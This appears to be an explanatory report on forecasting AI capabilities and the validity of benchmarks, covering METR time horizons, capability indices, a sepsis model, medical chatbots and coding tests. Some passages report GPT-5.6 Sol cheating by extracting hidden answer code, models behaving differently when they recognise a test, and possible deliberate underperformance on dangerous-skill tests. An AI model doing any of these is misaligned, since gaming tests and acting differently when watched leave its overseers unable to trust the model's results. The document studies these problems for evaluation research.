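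1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in total. METR averages the times of the successful attempts (using a geometric mean) to get the task's human time.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that shows how the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, increases.
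4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve in the third step is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the log-odds are zero, so the task length t satisfies log₂(t) = α/β.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. Its chance of completing an eight-hour task is then 35%, and its 80% horizon is only 48 minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability could give it only tasks that take about a minute or less.

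That last figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the model instead has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time, the same four-hour horizon leads to different results:

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers can identify the risk of failure at each point within a task from repeated runs, but not from time-horizon curves.

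Task length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If only length mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed about 60% of the time. This actually happened 83% of the time. A four-hour horizon may therefore mean that a model nearly always completes about half of the four-hour tasks and nearly always fails the others, and a user can't tell from the horizon which half her task is in.

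Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. If they were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the growth rate would be right. The growth rate would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks. It may well differ, because the long tasks rely more often on estimates, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

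### The latest values

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's later estimates as 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

METR's 95% interval for the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50% runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate this length, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the collection. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the January 2026 revision, had already increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

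On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports new results on a new set of tasks, some of them far longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

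Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on which models METR includes:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

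The 131-day and 89-day figures predate a correction in March 2026, when METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A range around an extrapolated date can make the date look more certain than it is. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's trend to estimate when the time horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year. It gets a range for each date by refitting the line 10,000 times to random selections of the models. The range shows how much the date depends on the choice of models, but leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper also follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models may not affect the line.

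### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rules can matter more than the choice of models. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

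METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take about a year and a half if horizons double every four months. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the second interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

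Someone who wants to use the model for programming should probably count cheating as failure, since a program that passes the tests by reading the answers is useless to her. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answers as programming skill.

METR based its view of the model's capabilities partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That view may be the best available judgement, but it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

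### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover one collection of tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. The index uses a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark like a single exam question. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope for each benchmark sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A simple average wouldn't work, because old models haven't been tested on the new benchmarks and new models score close to 100% on the old ones.

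If some models have been tested on two benchmarks, we can put the benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Suppose every slope is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0, and Model Y scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Y scores only 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model Z scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4. We can now compare X and Z, although they have no benchmark in common.

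The index then converts capabilities to points. Unlike hours of human work, the points have no meaning outside the index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

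Progress may have sped up more at Anthropic. METR concluded from the company's data that by October 2026 it was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, so a forecaster who sees only public models may estimate a different trend.

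METR also warned that the index measures easy-to-check tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

A single scale can hide large differences between domains. Suppose one model has a capability of 3 in coding and 1 in legal drafting, and another has 2 in both. If the two domains are weighted equally, both models have an index of 2, which implies a 50% chance of success on any task of difficulty 2. But the first model's true chances are 73% in coding and 27% in legal drafting. Even within AI research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that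 involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecaster in 2025 could have started from OpenAI's o3, released that April, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's paper put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the organisation added that it might have fallen to four months in 2024. Extending each rate from o3 gives these forecasts:

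| Model | Forecast at 7 months per doubling | Forecast at 4 months per doubling | METR's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10 hours | 35 hours | about a work week |

The faster trend predicted progress well, while the slower trend's predictions were far too low by September. But METR changed its tasks between these estimates. In 2025 nobody knew which rate would continue, and the slower one was based on six years of data.

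Cotra, who now works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra reached roughly her 80th percentile months before the end of the year. One such result isn't enough to show that her range was too narrow, since outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 80th percentile a fifth of the time.

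Other forecasters have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

Expectations of a sudden jump have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about three hours. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but without the very large jump those arguments suggested.

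People also disagree about how accurate *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in real work at OpenAI. Both may be right, because Mowshowitz compares the speed of AI development and Naam compares the length of tasks, so people have to agree beforehand on what they will measure if they want to grade a forecast.

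### From a general trend to a particular domain

A company that uses agents for self-contained programming tasks with automatic tests can reasonably expect the best models to handle longer tasks in six months, because its tasks resemble METR's. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it would grow by a factor of about 2 to 3 in that time. Over two years, the same rates give a factor of 11 to 100, which is too wide a range for most plans.

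A company that negotiates contracts has less of the evidence it needs, because a software trend doesn't show how well current models negotiate or how fast they are improving at it. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours in software and 1 hour in negotiation. If both horizons double every four months, the negotiation horizon will reach 16 hours in 16 months. If it doubles every eight months instead, it will take 32 months, and by then the software horizon will have grown 256-fold. A general trend based mostly on software would look much the same in both cases.

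There is some reason to expect progress to differ in speed across tasks. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review).

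In some domains, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. When METR tried to extend its method to video understanding, it found only a weak correlation between how long a task took people and whether models succeeded. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A company in such a domain could still track how often each new generation of models succeeds at its own tasks, without converting that rate to hours.

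Extrapolating a trend requires tasks on which at least some models succeed. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A score of zero gives a forecaster no growth rate to extend. The models may be improving in ways the score doesn't yet show, as can happen when an answer counts only if every token is right, so useful designs could be one generation away or many. Giving partial marks for each design might reveal a trend sooner.

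## Whether test results carry over to real use

A trend in test scores is useful to a company only if systems that do better on the tests also do better at the company's own work. External validity is the degree to which a result found under one set of conditions holds under others. A test can have good construct validity but lack external validity. For example, a driving test in city traffic may measure city driving well but be a poor guide to how a car will do on a mountain pass.

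In some image-recognition tasks, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data almost perfectly. But results in hospitals, among members of the public and in software projects have often fallen well short of test scores.

### What changes between a test and real use

Suppose an online shop tests a customer-service agent before releasing it. At least five things can change once customers arrive:

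| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | mostly simple refunds | more disputes and unusual orders |
| Users | a language model playing a customer | people who leave out details or lose patience |
| Tools | a copy of the order database that always responds | live systems that sometimes fail |
| Length of the work | a few messages | a case that lasts several days |
| Standard of success | the database shows the right refund | the customer gets the money and the problem is solved |

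A distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives. The shop can correct for some shifts without collecting new results. If the agent correctly handles 90% of refunds and 40% of disputes, it scores 80% on a test made up of 80% refunds and 20% disputes. If 60% of real requests are disputes and the agent does as well on each kind as it did in the test, it will correctly handle 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of all requests.

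This correction fails if the success rates themselves change, for example because real customers describe their disputes less clearly. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that real work is typically more complex and varied than tests. A system will therefore probably meet combinations of demands that nobody tested.

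### When familiar data predict new data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a favourable case. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on two sets of data. One set came from the same source as the training data, and the other was out-of-distribution, such as satellite photos from later years. For many pairs of data sets, the two accuracies followed a straight line after a transformation:

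Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b are constants for each pair of data sets. If a is 0 and b is 0.7, the line gives these forecasts:

| Accuracy on familiar data | Forecast for new data |
|---|---|
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 95% |

The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models when the new data were a re-creation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For the satellite photos, it explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line, and training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

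Finding a and b normally requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to reduce the need for labels by comparing how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar and new data. Measuring this agreement requires no labels. When agreement on new data is linearly related to agreement on familiar data, accuracy tends to follow nearly the same line.

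Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation for the pattern. It treats two classes of images as two clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. If a shift moves the clouds in a random direction, that direction will almost never line up with the one that matters for a particular classifier, so the shift affects all the classifiers in much the same way. The explanation fails if someone chooses the shift to defeat particular models, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds.

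The researchers tested the last condition by adding random noise to images. The line explained 44% of the variation with ordinary noise, which changes the shape of the clouds, and 93% with noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

The relation between accuracy on familiar and new data also did not hold in a medical task. Models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

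### Failures hidden inside a good average

Even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher average accuracy on new data, the pattern may not hold for some groups of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and found some that made up more than half of the test set.

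Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 60 of one kind and 40 of another. Model X diagnoses 95% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second, for an average of 85%. Model Y diagnoses 80% and 85% correctly, for an average of 82%. The hospital would choose X for its higher average, though X is less accurate than Y for the 40 patients in the second group.

Test results can fail to carry over when a model relies on a clue found only in some places. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a model that learns to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays. At a hospital that doesn't use the marking, the model may miss the disease. In the study, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

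Salaudeen and colleagues looked for groups where the relation fails, so their results show that such groups exist but not how often a user will meet one. Standard test sets may also make such failures look rarer than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the relation appears on many of these test sets because they leave out the shifts that make misleading clues harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that the relation holds for the particular shift and group of cases.

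### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The base system here is a forecaster, so its AUROC measures how well it predicts sepsis, not how well someone else can predict its success.

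Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients had sepsis. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged about 22 of them (33%), along with about 159 patients who didn't have sepsis (17% of those without it).

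Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team used a clinical definition, which they considered more meaningful to patients and hospitals. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

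Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis:

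| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. Two changes may have helped. Each site adapted the model to its own past patients before using it, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the second version on the same clinical definition that the four-site study used. Since every site adapted the model, the study can't show how well it would work without adaptation.

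The thresholds would not have carried over between sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. A high AUROC didn't guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, partly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

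Using the model may also have affected the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. This would make some alerts look correct when they weren't. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the change of model, which makes a large effect less likely.

### Medical advice in the hands of the public

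Unlike the sepsis model, which calculates its scores automatically from a patient's records, a chatbot depends on what the patient decides to type. Medical exams for language models leave this step out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured how much it matters in a randomised study of 1,298 people.

Doctors wrote ten descriptions of medical situations for the study. The participants read descriptions from this set, named conditions that could explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

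| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. Gaps in the models' knowledge were therefore not the main obstacle to naming a condition.

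The models alone scored higher than participants using them, by at least 60 percentage points for identifying conditions but only about 12 for choosing a course of action. Subtracting a fixed amount from the models' scores therefore wouldn't have predicted how well people did with them. Tests with simulated patients also failed to predict the problems that real people had.

Participants were imagining symptoms, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or take the advice more seriously. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, though a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

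### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified requires only that a change pass its tests, but the maintainers of a real project also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the program and avoids breaking anything the tests don't cover.

METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so even good code wouldn't have scored 100%.

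METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers approve 25 of its changes. The adjusted figure is 25 / 0.68, or about 37, which is 23 points below the test score. The average gap in METR's study was about 24 points, and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The result updates a smaller METR study from 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the passing changes that METR reviewed was ready to use. Neither study shows that the models couldn't have written acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. A company whose programmers will revise the code can expect a smaller drop from the benchmark score than one that plans to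 use the code unread. Halving the score would be a rough guide for models and projects like those METR studied, but the ratio may differ elsewhere.

### How errors combine in tests of agents

A test of an agent often has three stages. Someone, or a language model, generates the tasks, a simulator plays the user or the environment, and a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a model of how errors at these stages combine:

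V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Each V runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the stage introduces no error:

- V₁ is the overlap between the test's mix of tasks and the ideal mix.
- V₂ is the agreement between an agent's results with simulated users and with real ones.
- V₃ is the agreement between the grader and an independent human reference, after correcting for agreement by chance.

In the online shop example, 80% of test requests were for refunds, compared with 40% of real ones. The two mixes overlap by 60%, so V₁ is 0.6. If V₂ is 0.8 and V₃ is 0.75, the limit on V_total is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36. Caban advises against using a test for important decisions without further validation if the limit is 0.5 or less, and recommends redesigning the test if the limit is 0.3 or less.

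The 0.36 is neither a forecast of the agent's success rate nor a multiplier for its score. It also counts every mismatch in the mix of tasks as lost information, even though the shop could correct for the mismatch exactly if the agent's success rates on refunds and disputes stayed the same.

The model also assumes that errors at the three stages are independent. If each V is read as the share of tasks that a stage handles properly, independent errors would leave 36% of tasks sound at all three stages. That share would be 15% if the errors never fell on the same tasks and 60% if they overlapped as much as possible, so under this reading the product is not a true upper limit.

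Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem. Caban's bigger concern is that the formula will be too optimistic. If one company's models generate the tasks, simulate the users and grade the results, those models may share biases that estimates from other tests don't capture.

Errors can also cancel out in the average. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with real people in four countries on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers. The simulations made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of hard tasks and 70% of moderate ones with real users, but on 30% and 80% with simulated ones. If half the tasks are hard and half are moderate, both averages are 55%, so the simulation looks accurate. But it would underestimate the agent's success rate at a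 company whose tasks are mostly hard.

Caban applied the model to four published benchmarks but didn't have enough information to calculate V_total for any of them. The estimate of V₁ for τ-bench is 0.62, because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The estimates of V₂ come from retail tasks and are 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Multiplying V₁ by V₂ would combine results from different populations of cases, which Reynolds warns against.

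V₃ causes a larger difficulty. Three of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, grade results with a fixed rule, so there is no disagreement between graders to measure. Such a rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A program that checks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, agreement between this kind of word matching and human graders was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automated grader, a single language model, reached 0.57, while agreement between two people was 0.84.

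For SWE-bench, the formula's V₂ is 1.00 because the benchmark has no simulated users, and its V₃ is undefined. The formula therefore has no value for the loss that METR measured when maintainers replaced automated tests as graders. It works better as a list of places to look for errors than as a way to calculate how much a score is worth.

### Contamination

A test also loses external validity if its questions were in the model's training data but the user's questions weren't. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and solves the other questions at a rate a, its score will be:

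score = m + (1 − m) · a

Suppose one model has memorised none of a test's questions and solves 80% of them. Another has memorised 40% of the questions and solves 75% of the rest, so its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. The second model scores higher on the test but would do worse on new questions.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, among the faults that benchmark accuracy can't expose. To detect it, evaluators must either check whether particular texts were in the training data or use questthat developers have kept out of it. Prunty and colleagues consider psychological tests especially vulnerable because the tests are small and many have been published. A model may pass a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs by matching it to similar puzzles, then fail in an unfamiliar conversation.

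Memorisation matters less when users ask the same questions as the test. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol doesn't mind if the model has memorised the answer. But a forecast based on the test score fails when a user needs the model to work out something it hasn't seen.

### When a model recognises a test

A secret set of new questions protects against memorised answers, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Test prompts can have unusually tidy instructions, invented company names or an obvious temptation to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

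Developers have reported that models sometimes mention in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. This recognition matters for predicting behavior in real use only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The intervention may have had other effects, so it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use.

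Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the observed rate will be 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Tests could also understate a model's ability if it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills.

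Whether a model recognises a test matters more for some forecasts than others. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, and it may have been trying its best anyway. But a test of whether a model follows rules when nobody is watching depends on the model not realising that it is being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of real use, though models that get better at spotting tests may notice smaller differences. Even if a model rarely mentions being tested in its written reasoning, it may still recognise tests.

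## Research steps that could make validity more predictable

A forecast can fail because the predictor had too few examples, its examples came from tests that weren't comparable, the new cases have unfamiliar demands, or the outcome is partly chance. No single research step would fix all of these problems. Sharing results for individual questions should come first, since most of the other steps need those results, and training systems to be more predictable should come last.

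### Results for individual questions

Burnell and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) for publishing results for each test instance. Zhou, Casares and colleagues cite the article when they explain that both assessors and methods based on task demands need such data.

Published results of this kind are still rare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format and a public database for test results. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 overall scores for 22,235 models. A companion file can hold each question, the model's answer and its score, but contributors don't have to supply one.

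Sharing the records of a test takes little work once someone has run it, because the project's software converts the logs of three widely used testing programs. The researchers conservatively estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents and of models that reason at length. Developers may be more concerned about exposing their models' mistakes than about the work of sharing detailed records.

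To check whether this step works, researchers could train one assessor on a tenth of the shared records and another on all of them, then compare their AUROC on benchmarks left out of both training sets. If training on all the records doesn't raise the AUROC, forecasters need a different kind of data.

### Records that make scores comparable

Pooling results helps only if scores with the same label come from the same test. Published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, include 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. An assessor trained on both sets of records could treat this difference as random variation.

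Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to expose such differences. The system combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each result, a card shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are known, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. In the audit mentioned earlier, 93.9% of results did not include the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 95.6% did not include the limit on answer length.

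Developers' reports were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The outside groups reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 sets of scores reported by several organisations, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Benchmarks that attract several testers may not be typical, so this rate may not apply to other scores.

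Software fills in the cards, so they take little extra work, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. Reuel and colleagues also chose not to grade developers or set a minimum standard, so developers who leave a field blank face no penalty beyond the visible gap. The cards will have helped forecasters if the recorded settings explain most of the disagreement between reports, because forecasters can then correct for those settings.

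### Repeated trials

Some disagreement would remain even with identical settings, because many models choose their words partly at random. Researchers need to know how much disagreement is irreducible before they try to build a better predictor.

Running a model twice on each question gives a simple estimate of the lowest Brier score a forecast can reach. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, that lowest score is p(1 − p), and two independent runs differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the rate at which the runs differ across many questions therefore estimates the lowest average score, without the downward bias that affects the consistency measure when there are few attempts.

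Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection, and compared each score with the official one. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched, which the researchers consider consistent with random sampling. If each score is simply right or wrong, an 8% disagreement rate implies that the lowest Brier score an assessor could expect is about 0.04. If an assessor scored 0.15 on that benchmark, the other 0.11 would come from ignorance, and better features might reduce it.

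Other mismatches were not due to chance. On one benchmark, the official answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, but the rerun produced real answers. On another, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected different questions. Researchers who counted such cases as chance would set the limit too high and might give up too early on improving a predictor.

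Repeating a whole benchmark doubles its cost, but a random sample of questions is usually enough. With 1,000 questions and an 8% disagreement rate, the 95% interval for the limit runs from about 0.03 to 0.05. The estimates are useful if they show where progress is possible. If they do, better assessors should improve the score most on benchmarks where the current score is far above the limit.

### Harder questions and more combinations of demands

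A large gap between an assessor's score and the limit may mean that the assessor was trained on too narrow a set of examples. The ADeLe battery, for instance, has few questions that are hard for current models and misses many combinations of demands. Six levels on each of 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, so no test set can include them all.

Software testers have a similar problem and often test every pair of settings rather than every full combination. Any two ADeLe scales have 36 combinations of levels, and each question covers one combination for every pair of scales. Covering all the pairs would take at least 36 questions, or 1,080 for thirty examples of each combination. In practice it would take more, and some combinations may be impossible, such as a graduate-level chemistry question that requires no verbal comprehension. Testing pairs also misses failures that occur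 only when three demands coincide.

The main cost is paying experts to write very hard questions, so designers could save money by screening ideas first. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on a benchmark, given a description of it. On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the mean.

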